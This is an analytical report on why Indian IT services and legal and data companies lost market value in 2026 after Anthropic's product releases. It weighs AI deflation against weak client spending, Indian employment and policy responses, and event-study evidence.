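The price of TCS shares, a fair guide to the sector's, hardly moved in the weeks after the selloff, going from 2,637 rupees on 27 February to 2,589 around its results of 9 April (DSIJ's *Indian IT giant announces Q4 results*). IT shares then fell again, and by 4 July the combined market value of the five largest IT companies had slipped to that of Reliance Industries alone. Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, Wipro, HCL Tech* (2026) attributed the decline to both AI disruption and weak demand.

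By mid-September the Nifty IT had lost about 21% for the year, according to Dugar. That put it at around 30,000, close to February's lowest close and more than a fifth below its close on 3 February. TCS shares did worse. They closed at 2,075 rupees on 8 October, down 35.7% for the year and not far above their 12-month low of 1,976, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). They had lost about 8% in the previous month, even though Accenture's good results had lifted Infosys and Wipro shares on 1 October.

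TCS lost about as many rupees a share between April and October as it had in February, and this time its profit was steady, at 137 billion rupees in the March quarter and 139 billion in the September quarter. The weak rupee inflates these profit figures, so they are less favourable for foreign shareholders. The shares traded at about 17 times annualised profit at the end of February and between 13 and 14 times on 8 October. As in February, investors had lowered their expectations for later years, but no single product release explained the change.

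### AI deflation or weak client spending

Spending was weak before Anthropic's 2026 releases. On its results call for the September quarter of 2025, Infosys described volumes as soft and attributed most of its growth to higher realisation, the revenue it earns for each unit of work. A year later volumes were still soft, and Infosys also reported pressure on prices. Anthropic's 2026 releases therefore can't have caused the soft volumes, although AI may have prolonged them. The price pressure is newer and fits AI deflation better, especially as Sanghrajka tied it to productivity, but it isn't conclusive evidence because suppliers also cut prices when there is too little work.

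Growth by sector gives another way to look at it. The companies draw the lines between sectors differently, so only large gaps mean much.

| Growth on year, September quarter | Infosys | TCS |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Manufacturing | −0.7% | 4.2% |
| Retail and consumer | −7.7% | −1.0% |
| Technology | −17.3% | 4.8% |
| Life sciences | 32.5% | 0.5% |
| Energy and utilities | 7.3% | 5.7% |
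| North America, all sectors | −1.5% | 1.5% |

Business from retail clients is weak at both companies, which fits poor client spending. Retailers have no obvious reason to adopt AI for their software sooner than banks, and Sanghrajka blamed lower discretionary budgets, which pay for projects that clients can put off.

AI deflation should show up first among technology clients, because they write a lot of code and adopt new tools early. Infosys's 17.3% fall in this sector is weak evidence of it, since TCS grew by 4.8% in roughly the same sector and Infosys may have lost a few big clients or projects. Infosys's 32.5% growth in life sciences is also weak evidence about AI's effect, because it probably comes from one or two contracts or an acquisition.

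Slow total growth, Wipro's shrinking workforce and Infosys's lower forecast are among the most quoted figures, but all three could result either from clients needing fewer hours of work because of AI or from clients having less to spend. The fall in non-AI revenue is also inconclusive, since it may partly reflect companies reclassifying existing work as AI.

Weak spending also explains only part of the results, because some suppliers are still finding work. Accenture grew 7% in the quarter to August, partly through acquisitions, although a general freeze on budgets should have held it back too. HCLTech and Infosys sell similar services to similar clients and have access to the same AI models, yet one now expects to grow by 2.5% to 4% this year and the other by 1% to 2%. AI deflation and client budgets should affect both similarly, so most of that gap probably comes from which contracts each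 company has won and lost.

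## The argument in India over its labour-intensive services model

Millions of Indians who own no IT shares still depend on these companies. India's technology industry directly employs 5.95 million people. Nasscom, the industry's trade body, estimated its revenue at $315 billion in the year to March 2026, up 6.1% from the year before, according to Outlook Business. Exports brought in $246 billion of that (DQIndia's *Nasscom outlook*). The $315 billion covers IT services, outsourced office work, engineering, software products and hardware.

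NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap from the government's policy think tank, puts the industry at about 7% of national output. Its exports also help India pay for imports. If AI cut the industry's export prices by 3% a year, India would earn about $7 billion a year less in foreign currency. That estimate is probably too high for now, since some of these exports are engineering work that AI has changed less. The industry's salaries also support demand for flats, cars and restaurants in cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad. That effect is hard to measure, because people who lost these jobs would find others and still spend something.

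Shareholders, employees and the country can fare differently. If Infosys does the same work at the same price with fewer people, its shareholders gain, but the next year's graduates lose job opportunities. If an American bank moves the work from Infosys to its own office in Hyderabad, Infosys loses business, but India keeps the jobs and the exports. People in this argument often seem to disagree only because one is talking about companies and the other about jobs.

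### Did the companies wait too long?

Some warnings came before the selloff. The blogger gulzar05 (2025) complained in August 2025 that India's top ten software companies spent 1% of revenue on research and development, while China's top ten spent more than 8%. The blogger argued that Indian companies should have been moving into products, but were instead cutting jobs and hiring less to get more out of their existing workforce. In January 2026 Jefferies named IT services among India's vulnerabilities to AI, according to Business Today's *How India's IT sector is facing up to the AI threat*.

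Zerodha reviewed a year of the companies' results calls and concluded that, by the spring, their own managers had also publicly disowned the old method of growing by adding engineers, even though clients were still signing contracts. Some managers said they were disrupting their own business before somebody else did.

Rohit Tandon, who leads Deloitte's AI practice in the United States, told Business Standard in October that nobody could expect the big Indian companies "in their current shape and form" to lead the change (*India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model*, 2026). He pointed out that in America the change came from OpenAI and Anthropic, not from Microsoft, Oracle or SAP. He expects new Indian companies to take the opportunity because they have no old business to protect.

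Deloitte competes with Indian IT companies for AI work, so Tandon is not a neutral judge. A company can also make money from a change it doesn't lead. Microsoft, one of Tandon's examples, sells OpenAI's models inside its products. Tandon's argument gives more reason to doubt that TCS or Infosys will invent the next important product than to think they will disappear.

NITI Aayog wants Indian IT companies to build products, and recommends that they spend 1% to 2% of revenue on research and development. If the blogger's figure is right, the largest companies already reach the bottom of that range. They may still fall short, though, because NITI Aayog's definition of research and development excludes work for a particular client and the installation of other companies' AI.

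The main obstacle is a lack of existing products and product skills, rather than money. Spending another 1% of revenue, about $300 million a year, would reduce TCS's profit by roughly 5%. Thomson Reuters, a much smaller company, was already spending more than $200 million a year on generative AI alone, but it was improving products it already sold. TCS has few products, and its workforce has spent its career on clients' projects. NITI Aayog notes that Indian technology workers in general have been trained for services and lack skills such as product management.

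India's software product companies are mostly separate from its IT services firms. About 3,500 sell software by subscription, and more than 20 have reached a valuation of $1 billion. Together they have 1% to 3% of the world market. NITI Aayog estimates that software products could add $20 billion to $25 billion of revenue by 2035, less than a tenth of the IT industry's present size.

In its roadmap, NITI Aayog estimates that the industry would have to grow by at least 10% a year, to revenue of $750 billion to $850 billion by 2035, to keep its share of a fast-growing economy. It lists five new lines of business, including AI agents, software products and data centres, and expects them to bring in $100 billion to $120 billion. It calculates that even if all five succeed, the industry will still be $250 billion to $300 billion short of the revenue it needs.

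### The case for adaptation

Nasscom has been the most consistent optimist. It responded to the alarm over Claude Cowork by saying that such tools would add to what Indian companies can do and would not let clients bypass them, according to NDTV's *AI Won't Replace Indian Tech Services, Will Reinvent And Amplify Them*. In June its president, Rajesh Nambiar, said that Indian companies had guided clients through several changes of technology over three decades and that AI would be another, according to IANS's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). Cognizant's Ravi Kumar, who also chairs a Nasscom forum, said companies would now need help to install AI securely, redesign their work around it and set rules for its use.

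India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February, in the middle of the selloff. Infosys and Anthropic announced their partnership on the summit's second day, which fit the optimists' argument, but Indian IT shares rose for only one day.

In October, Infosys's chairman, Nandan Nilekani, was still dismissing fears of job losses in Indian IT, calling them "hogwash" and "disaster marketing" (Rediff, *Nandan Nilekani*, 2026). He argued that AI requires complicated changes inside a client's business, which means more work for IT companies, and that it will create new kinds of jobs, particularly in small businesses. Later that month Infosys cut its growth forecast but kept adding staff, which supported his case on jobs more than on revenue.

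Revenue figures support the appeal to history. According to NITI Aayog, India's technology services grew by 6% to 7% a year from 2015 to 2020, when large companies were moving to cloud computing, and by 11% to 13% a year during the pandemic. Growth then slowed to 7% or 8%, and NITI Aayog now puts it at 4% to 5%.

Those earlier changes also brought jobs because the companies grew mainly by hiring, but that link is now much weaker. In the year to March 2026, revenue rose 6.1% and the number of employees only 2.3%, so revenue per employee rose by almost 4%. If that continues, the industry's revenue must grow by almost 4% a year just to keep the same number of employees. None of the four largest IT companies was growing that fast in the September quarter. Revenue and staff numbers are only loosely related, though, and TCS has recently added staff faster than revenue.

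AI may differ from cloud computing in how much labour its adoption requires. A client that moved to the cloud needed engineers to move, test and reconnect its programs. When a client adopts AI, the AI can do part of the equivalent work, such as reading old code and writing tests. There may be as many projects as before, or more, but each needs fewer people.

Clients seem to need help with AI. In November the brokerage Systematix expected demand to continue because companies need help connecting AI to their systems, managing their data and using AI on a large scale (WebIndia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026)). It is less clear how much they will pay for it. In June Nasscom put the industry's AI services revenue at $10 billion to $12 billion, less than 4% of the total. It also said that more than 2 million employees had AI skills, including 100,000 to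 200,000 with advanced skills.

The industry earns about $53,000 per employee. At that rate, the AI revenue accounts for roughly 190,000 to 230,000 people, close to the number with advanced skills, so most of the 2 million must be doing work that clients don't yet pay for as AI work. They may be doing their old jobs faster, which adds to AI deflation.

### Entry-level jobs

A fourth group worries less about whether Infosys will survive than about whether it will keep hiring graduates. NITI Aayog estimates that retraining and redeployment could protect about 1.5 million jobs that AI puts at risk, mainly junior ones, equal to a quarter of the industry's present workforce. The think tank's chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, calls the challenge one of "transition" rather than displacement, but many of those 1.5 million people would have to do different work.

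*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, gives the most detailed account of how this could happen. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks. AI usually takes over some of the tasks and leaves the rest. If a call-centre worker spends most of the day on password resets and order queries, and AI answers those, the remaining calls may be too few to fill a job. The employer then gives the difficult calls from five desks to one experienced person, and four jobs are lost even though AI took over only part of each.

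Junior staff are more exposed because employers give them the routine tasks, which are also how they learn. A tester who has spent two years finding other people's mistakes is better at designing a system than someone who has not. A company that stops hiring testers saves money immediately but may run short of designers in 2032.

Call centres are the clearest case. Ravindran and colleagues collected prices from several industry guides:

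| Way of answering a call in India | Cost per minute (rupees) |
|---|---|
| Human agent, including office and management | 8–20 |
| Voice AI that a supplier runs and supports | 4–9 |
| Voice AI that the client sets up itself | 0.4–2, before support and integration |

The researchers say a human agent costs four to five times as much as managed voice AI, but their own figures show a cost of only about twice as much, a gap small enough that it could close. They cite a Gartner forecast that by 2030 resolving a query with generative AI will cost more than $3, as data centres become more expensive and AI companies stop selling below cost. At the exchange rate they use, $3 pays for between 13 and 32 minutes of an Indian agent's time, which is enough for most calls. They also point to companies such as Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, that brought people back after AI-first customer service disappointed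 them. Indian callers who raise several problems at once, or switch languages mid-sentence, are still hard for AI to serve.

The cost argument against call-centre jobs is strong in 2026 but depends partly on current prices. Gita Gopinath, the Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, was similarly cautious at the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting, saying only that business-process outsourcing "is going to be impacted by AI".

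Concern about graduate hiring at IT companies goes beyond the evidence. Ravindran and colleagues report that India's top IT companies added just 17 employees, net, between April and December 2025, and interpret this as a sharp fall in demand for entry-level workers. But a net figure doesn't show who was hired and who left. TCS was restructuring in those months, and many of the people who lost their jobs were probably not entry-level workers. HCLTech and Infosys have since hired thousands of graduates. The researchers also acknowledge that they used selected examples, not a representative sample of Indian jobs.

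The fear could still prove right. Nasscom itself now accepts that AI is affecting entry-level roles by automating routine code analysis and testing, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). A good year for graduates at two companies would not offset a lasting decline in call centres, which hire many people who could not get a job at Infosys.

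### Foreign companies' own offices

Multinationals' global capability centres are the most likely new employers for IT companies' staff. India had 2,117 of these centres in the year to March 2026, with 2.36 million employees and revenue of $98.4 billion, according to Nasscom and Zinnov's *The GCC Value Orbit* (2026).

The centres added nearly 200,000 people that year and IT-services companies 110,000, according to figures from the staffing company TeamLease Digital in TechRepublic's *India GCCs Lead AI and Cloud Hiring as IT Services Trail* (2026). The centres hired more than the IT-services companies for the third year running. Companies prefer to keep AI work in their own offices when it involves confidential data, regulated systems or models they have built themselves.

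TeamLease's figures add up to 310,000 new jobs, but Nasscom counted only 135,000 for the whole technology industry. TeamLease may include companies that Nasscom leaves out, or one of the counts may be wrong, so the size of the shift is less certain than its direction. If Nasscom's total is right and includes the centres, and the centres did add 200,000 people, the rest of the industry shrank by about 65,000.

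A survey by the recruitment firm Taggd, reported in IANS's *52 pc of India's GCCs eye workforce expansion in FY27* (2026), found that the centres fill 78% of jobs from outside, and that 41% of those recruits come from IT services. So about a third of all hires come from companies like TCS. On 200,000 jobs a year, that is around 64,000 people. The true figure is higher, because the centres also replace people who leave, but absorbing 1.5 million people would still take many years.

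The centres also want more experienced people. TeamLease found that mid-level and senior staff made up more than 77% of the centres' hiring, up from 60% in 2023. Quess, another staffing company, found that 56% of demand in the June quarter was for people with four to 12 years' experience (IANS's *Role-adjacent reskilling emerges as key AI talent strategy for India GCCs* (2026)). In Taggd's survey, new graduates made up 16% of planned hiring. If the centres hire at last year's pace, that would be about 32,000 graduates across more than 2,000 centres. Infosys alone plans to hire about 20,000.

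An engineer with eight years at Wipro has a good chance of finding work at a bank's centre, perhaps for more money. A graduate's chance is much smaller, because the centres have relied on IT companies to train people first. If IT companies hire fewer beginners, the centres will eventually have fewer experienced people to recruit, unless they train more of their own.

The centres' hiring has also slowed. The Week (2026) reported in June that it fell 4% in April from the month before, and that some of the larger centres had been shrinking for several quarters. Demand for technology staff fell another 3.5% between the June and September quarters, while the share of that demand for AI, data and cybersecurity staff rose from 25.8% to 30.3%, according to Makhana Mornings' *GCC hiring demand cools, but specialist skills gain ground* (2026). These figures imply that demand for those specialists grew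 by about 13% in three months, while demand for other technology staff fell by about 9%.

This is partly because the centres are retraining their own staff. Back-end developers are becoming AI engineers, and software testers are moving to automated testing. This is good for those employees but leaves fewer vacancies for outsiders. Business Today's *AI changes the GCC playbook in India* (2026) reported at the end of September that up to 30,000 jobs at the centres could be lost. That is little more than 1% of their staff, and in Taggd's survey twice as many centres planned to grow as to shrink. But the centres use the same AI agents as everyone else, so they cannot permanently protect workers from automation.

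### Training, computing power and support for workers

The government already had AI and training programmes before the selloff. KPMG (2026) lists the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for AI infrastructure and chips, and FutureSkills Prime, which offers training for IT careers in smaller cities. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) had also proposed a national mission to train people for AI work. IANS's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) sets out the further support Nasscom requested on 24 November 2026 for the next national budget.

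| Measure | Stage | Main content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Running | 103 billion rupees for AI infrastructure and chips | KPMG |
| FutureSkills Prime | Running | Training that has reached 1.58 million people | KPMG |
| India AI Talent Mission | Proposed, October 2025 | Short AI courses, and AI teaching in schools and universities | NITI Aayog |
| National Workforce Transition Framework | Proposed, February 2026 | A running map of declining and growing jobs, with routes between them | NITI Aayog |
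| AI services transformation scheme | Requested, November 2026 | Three years of help with AI products and retraining | IANS |
| Wider tax deduction for job creation | Requested, November 2026 | Salary limit raised from 25,000 to 100,000 rupees a month | IANS |

The IndiaAI Mission is worth about $1.1 billion at February's exchange rate. Its extra computing power should help Indian start-ups and researchers, but it does little directly for software testers. NITI Aayog also wants Indian companies to build small AI models for fields such as banking and telecoms, and AI agents that work in Indian languages. These could sell well in India, where the industry earns about $40 billion a year, but they offer less protection to exports because American clients can already choose among several better-known models. Tandon thinks most companies will use a mixture of models and pick the cheaper one when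 speed doesn't matter, so a cheap Indian model may find some buyers abroad.

The count of 1.58 million training participants doesn't show how many got a better job. NITI Aayog seems aware of this problem, since it proposes tying course funding to whether people find work afterwards. Its map of declining jobs could also be useful, particularly to colleges that would otherwise keep preparing students for manual testing. But courses can't create vacancies, and the best evidence that vacancies exist comes from foreign companies' centres, where Quess estimated a shortage of 38% to 42% in AI and data skills. Those jobs mostly go to people with experience.

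Nasscom's scheme would use public money partly to retrain the staff of technology companies. TCS already trains its staff on a large scale without it, so the government could be paying large companies for training they already do. Smaller firms, which NITI Aayog says lack a structured way to redesign jobs and retrain people, would probably benefit more.

The tax change is aimed more directly at hiring. The present limit of 25,000 rupees a month excludes better-paid office jobs, and raising it would make each new recruit a little cheaper. The government's new labour codes, however, have made workers more expensive to employ by tying benefits more closely to wages. They cost TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro a combined 50 billion rupees or so in the December quarter of 2025. The charge was one-off, but Business Today argued that such costs make automation more attractive in an industry that spends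 60% to 70% of its budget on people.

These proposals offer much more to companies and people in training than to people who have just lost their jobs. Ravindran and colleagues want routes into new work, and rules on who is liable for AI's mistakes, in place before companies adopt AI faster. A 45-year-old team leader with a home loan may need six months' income as well as a certificate, but neither NITI Aayog nor Nasscom makes such income support a priority. The expert council that helped shape NITI Aayog's plan included the heads of Tech Mahindra and Genpact and a senior Nasscom official, which may explain why the plan deals more with approvals, taxes and trade missions than with redundancy.

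### What the two sides agreed on by November

In February Nasscom forecast 6.1% growth for India's tech sector, just after Indian IT companies had lost about $44 billion in market value. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech were signalling better demand in the year to March 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. Infosys, at least, later became less optimistic.

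By late November Nasscom had become more cautious, and most of the changes it described were ones pessimists had pointed to in February. It still maintained that AI would "reshape, not replace" the industry, but it also described a reset lasting 12 to 18 months, with only moderate growth. It said AI was narrowing the advantage of cheap labour, competition was increasing, some clients were taking work back, and revenue was becoming less dependent on adding staff.

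Whether new work will make up for the old remains in dispute. Nasscom mainly hopes that cheaper software will bring in small and medium-sized businesses that could never afford a custom system. This is plausible, but Indian IT companies are used to selling large contracts to large clients. A business that can spend $20,000 on software is expensive to find and serve from Bengaluru, and might get what it needs from a local freelancer with a coding agent. The big companies would have to sell something closer to a standard product, which brings back the doubts about their research spending.

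Nasscom's forecast is specific enough to check. A reset of 12 to 18 months would end between late 2027 and the middle of 2028, well before the year to March 2030, when CLSA expects new AI work to outweigh the lost revenue.

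## How far the falls can be traced to the AI releases, and how the cases differ

Most people arguing about India's IT companies, and many reporters, assumed that Anthropic's releases had caused the February falls. In *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, published by ABC News on 5 February, Zahn (2026) wrote that the selloff came in response to the Cowork plugins. The timing roughly fits, but investors had other news to react to on most of the worst days. Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a company's own news from the general movement of the market, which narrows the question but can't settle it.

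### How an event study works

Researchers first estimate how a share normally behaves, usually from a hundred or so trading days before the event. They fit a line that relates the share's daily return to the market's. The line has two numbers: α is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, and β is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. If R is the share's return on the day of the event and M is the market's, the abnormal return is

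AR = R − (α + β × M)

Adding up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days gives the cumulative abnormal return:

CAR = AR₁ + AR₂ + … + ARₙ

On 12 February, for example, Infosys fell about 5.5% in Mumbai and the Nifty 50 lost 0.6%. If Infosys has no drift of its own and normally moves one for one with the market (α is 0 and β is 1), the market accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the fall and the abnormal return is −4.9%. The exact β hardly matters here because the market barely moved, and a β of 1.3 would give an abnormal return of −4.7%.

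Whether −4.9% is unusual depends on how much the share moves on ordinary days. If its abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5% a day (an assumed figure), a fall of 4.9% is more than three times the usual variation, so it is probably not chance. Random daily moves partly cancel out, so the usual variation grows only with the square root of the number of days, and over February's 20 or so trading days it would be about 6.7%. Infosys lost about 21% that month, or about 20% after allowing for the market, which is also about three times the usual variation. But a month contains far more unrelated news than a day, so researchers prefer short windows.

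The choice of benchmark can matter more than β. The Nifty IT index also lost 5.5% on 12 February, so Infosys had an abnormal return of about zero when measured against other Indian IT companies. Both results are correct, because Infosys did much worse than the Indian market but about as well as its competitors.

An abnormal return also reflects everything else that affected the company that day. For Infosys on the 12th, that means Palantir's claim about faster SAP projects and any lingering worry about Claude Opus 4.6.

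### Service companies and banks with old code

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied this method to 31 companies listed in the United States. Eight are service vendors that help clients run or replace old computer systems, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven, including Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, are controls, and their average return is the benchmark.

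Gong chose three dates: 27 January, when Anthropic held a webinar on using Claude Code to deliver services to clients; 24 February, when Reuters reported the previous day's fall in IBM shares; and 5 March, when Anthropic published a study of AI's effects on jobs. The returns below cover three trading days, from the day before each date to the day after. The volume figures add up how far trading was above normal, measured in logarithms.

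| Group | Return, 27 January | Return, 24 February | Return, 5 March | Extra volume, 27 January | Extra volume, 24 February | Extra volume, 5 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight service vendors | −2.2% | −6.4% | 0.0% | −0.01 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sixteen financial firms | −1.0% | −2.6% | −3.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Seven controls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The controls' returns are zero by construction. None of the windows includes 3 February, and the sample has no legal publishers or financial-data companies, so Gong's results provide little evidence about Thomson Reuters or FactSet.

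The vendors' abnormal return over 24 and 25 February was only −0.9%, so about 5.5 points of their 6.4% fall came on the 23rd, the day of Anthropic's COBOL post. IBM's own 13.2% fall accounts for less than 2 of those points, so the other seven vendors must have lost an average of roughly 4% relative to the controls.

The COBOL post explains the fall in the financial firms less well. Cheaper modernisation should save banks money, yet these firms lost about 2.9% on the 23rd. Citrini's scenario, in which laid-off professionals struggle with their mortgages, is a better reason to sell bank shares. If the scenario lowered the vendors' shares as much as the financial firms', it accounts for about half of the vendors' fall that day, and the COBOL post may account for the rest.

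On each of the three days around 24 February, trading was about 28% above normal in the vendors' shares and about 26% above normal in the controls' shares. Investors were therefore trading technology shares heavily, but they marked down the vendors' shares in particular.

Gong also tested whether companies that mention COBOL, mainframes and similar terms more often in their filings fell further, and found no clear relationship. After allowing for those mentions, the vendors still did 2.6 points worse than the controls, a difference just short of statistical significance. The test probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes the eight vendors' returns were independent when all eight were reacting to the same news on the same day.

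The benchmark is a bigger problem, because the software index fell to a ten-month low on 23 February. Gong was therefore comparing the vendors with companies that investors were probably selling for similar reasons, and the vendors' fall would probably look larger against the whole market. The financial firms' 3.1% fall relative to the index around 5 March could partly reflect a rise in software shares. Gong calls the exercise exploratory, which seems right.

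### Studies of other AI releases

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked at many more releases: 29 from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 from other developers. For each share, they estimated over 13 weeks how its return moved with weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They then compared the fifth of shares whose returns rose most when this growth was higher with the fifth whose returns rose least or fell.

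From the day of a major release to five trading days later, the top fifth beat the bottom fifth by 1.7%. Adjusting for ordinary differences between companies, such as size and recent momentum, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Releases from the other developers had a smaller effect.

The gap began to open before the release date, perhaps because investors expected the release. A study that measures from the release day would then miss part of the effect. Alternatively, developers may tend to release models when enthusiasm for AI is already growing, in which case the measured effect would include a trend that had already begun.

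AI also moved shares in weeks without a major release. The top fifth beat the bottom fifth by an average of 0.60% a week, and by 0.34% when Borri and colleagues excluded weeks with a major release. Those averages imply that release weeks, roughly a quarter of the sample, accounted for a little over half of the total gap.

Thomson Reuters fell 16%, far more than the 1.7% gap, though part of the difference arises because an average over many companies usually moves less than a single company's shares. Yet the plugins were a smaller technical step than most of those releases, because they added no new model. The fall was probably so large partly because the legal plugin gave investors a concrete example of something they already feared.

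These exposure estimates are rough because each depends on only 13 weekly returns. Moderna has the most negative exposure in the S&P 500, though few people would expect a vaccine maker to be the company AI harms most.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Green, Li and Papanikolaou that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of the plugins. This is what one would expect if investors were pricing in the threat from Claude. But software shares were falling before the launch, and the evidence is weaker if these companies had already begun to underperform by then.

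The same paper suggests that a large rise in the use of agents was another cause. On OpenRouter, the tokens (units of text that models process) used by agents rose from 9 trillion in January to 21 trillion in February, and agents' share of all use rose from 30% to 45%. Investors who saw colleagues start to hand work to agents that month could have lowered their forecasts without reading about any particular release.

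There is also some evidence that share prices carry information about agents. The researchers measured how each company's shares moved with agent use before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. Companies whose shares tended to rise with agent use then had lower growth in job adverts. A one-standard-deviation difference in exposure went with 4.7% lower growth over six months, and there was no significant relationship before the release. Those companies may be saving on labour, though, rather than losing customers.

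Earlier AI news helped the shares of many companies where AI could do much of the work. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that after the release of ChatGPT, companies whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI earned daily returns 0.4% higher than less exposed companies. The effect was stronger for companies with data assets, according to Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski. An insurer that needs fewer claims clerks can keep the savings, but an outsourcing company that processes the insurer's claims has to pass some of its savings on to the insurer, so the same technology can raise the insurer's shares and lower the outsourcing company's.

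### What weakens the link to Anthropic

Anthropic released the plugins on Friday 30 January, but the steepest falls came the following Tuesday, after investors had had the weekend and all of Monday's session to react. An event study that covered only the release day and the next trading day would have missed those falls.

A delay like this has happened before. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares the releases of two Chinese AI models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but shares fell most between the 24th and the 27th, after outside analyses and the first usage figures had circulated. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, then lost 17.0%, while the S&P 500 lost 1.5%. The gap between Friday and Tuesday therefore doesn't rule out the plugins as a cause, but allowing for a delay makes it easier to pick a window after the fact that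 happens to contain a fall.

Software shares were also falling before the plugins came out. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell for six sessions in a row. This is consistent with Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026), which dates the start of the trillion-dollar loss to 28 January. At least two of the six sessions came before the release.

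Several companies had bad news of their own. Gartner published a weak forecast on the morning of 3 February, which also gave investors a reason to sell Accenture, and S&P Global published its own weak forecast on the 10th. RELX, Wolters Kluwer and LegalZoom seem to have had no such news on the 3rd, so their falls are easier to connect to the legal plugin.

Economic news matters most for the Indian companies. American jobs data may have contributed a little to the fall of 12 February. About a quarter of the Nifty IT index's 5.9% loss on 4 February reversed the gain made since the end of January, around the time of the trade deal with the United States.

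If the earlier declines had simply continued at the same pace, they would account for little of these falls. Thomson Reuters lost about 22% in 2025, or roughly 0.1% per trading day, compared with a fall of 16%. But shareholders who have watched a share drop for a year may sell on news they would once have ignored, so the plugin could have set off the selling without justifying its size.

The many press reports that blamed Anthropic are weaker evidence that its plugins caused the falls than they seem. Nolan, Zahn and ITPro all named the plugins within days, but reporters look for a cause after prices fall and rarely write about releases that don't affect prices. On 24 February Anthropic released plugins much closer to FactSet's business than the January ones. FactSet's shares rose 7% that day, presumably because Anthropic also announced it as a partner.

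Taboga points out that a release could have had a larger effect than the total fall in share prices, because good news in the same days may have offset part of it.

Which companies fell is better evidence of what caused a fall than how far they fell. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% in both of Taboga's cases, but different kinds of companies lost value. DeepSeek's model was cheap to train and run, so investors sold the companies that supply computing power. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, cost about as much as other leading models and mainly added a competitor. Two rival Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%, while the far more diversified Alibaba lost 0.7%. Such falls can also be poor predictors, since demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after the DeepSeek fall.

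Shares in four companies that sell legal information or services, each based in a different country, fell between 13% and 20% on 3 February. That would be a strange coincidence if the legal plugin had nothing to do with it. The plugin is a weaker explanation for the losses at MSCI and Experian, because no plugin did anything like their work. Most likely, the plugin set off the fall in legal shares, and fear about AI then spread to companies with little connection to the plugin.

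About half of February's fall in Indian IT shares came on the 4th and the 24th, the mornings after falls in American shares that investors had linked to Anthropic. Another quarter came on the 12th, when Anthropic was one of several possible causes. A reasonable guess is that the releases set off half of the month's fall, though Citrini's scenario probably contributed to the fall on the 24th.

### The companies compared

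The one-day falls below come from Morningstar, Reuters, Barchart and Rediff. The growth rates compare the latest period reported by early November with the same period a year earlier.

| Company | What it sells | Likely trigger | What else was going on | Fall | Revenue since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database and software | Legal plugin | A year of falling prices | 16%, 3 February | Up 10% |
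| RELX | Legal, scientific and risk data | Legal plugin | A year of falling prices | 14%, 3 February | Up 7% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Professional information and software | Legal plugin | Selling across the sector | 13%, 3 February | Up 6% |
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | Legal plugin | Selling across the sector | 19.7%, 3 February | Up 6.6%, but forecast cut |
| FactSet | Financial data and analysts' software | Spread of fear from legal shares | Selling across the sector | 10.5%, 3 February | Subscriptions up 7% |
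| Accenture | Consulting and outsourcing | Plugins or Gartner's results | Gartner's weak forecast | 8.7%, 3 February | Up 7%, partly from acquisitions |
| Infosys | IT services | American falls the day before | End of a short rally | 7.3%, 4 February | Up 1.5%, forecast cut twice |
| TCS | IT services | American falls the day before | End of a short rally | 7.0%, 4 February | Up about 2.8% |
| IBM | Mainframes, software and consulting | COBOL post | Citrini's scenario | 13.2%, 23 February | Consulting weak in the spring |

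The size of a company's one-day fall was a poor guide to how fast it has grown since. Infosys and TCS fell least and have grown most slowly, while Thomson Reuters fell more than twice as far and has grown fastest. Part of the reason is that the one-day figure understates how worried investors became about the Indian companies, whose shares kept falling for weeks. Infosys lost about as much over all of February as LegalZoom did in a day.

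Companies that own data have done better so far than companies that sell their employees' time. The four that sell mostly information are growing at 6% to 10%, against less than 3% at Infosys and TCS. Shares in those four have mostly done better too. Thomson Reuters and RELX traded above their 2 February prices by late October or early November, while the Nifty IT index was still close to its February low in mid-September.

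The data owners were already growing faster before February, though, so the change in growth is a fairer test. Growth rose from 9% to 10% in RELX's legal business and from 5.9% to 7.0% in FactSet's subscriptions. But growth at TCS outside India also rose slightly between the March and September quarters, from about 1.5% to 2.5%. Only Infosys clearly slowed, from 4.1% to 1.5%. On this measure, the data owners' lead is much smaller and depends heavily on Infosys.

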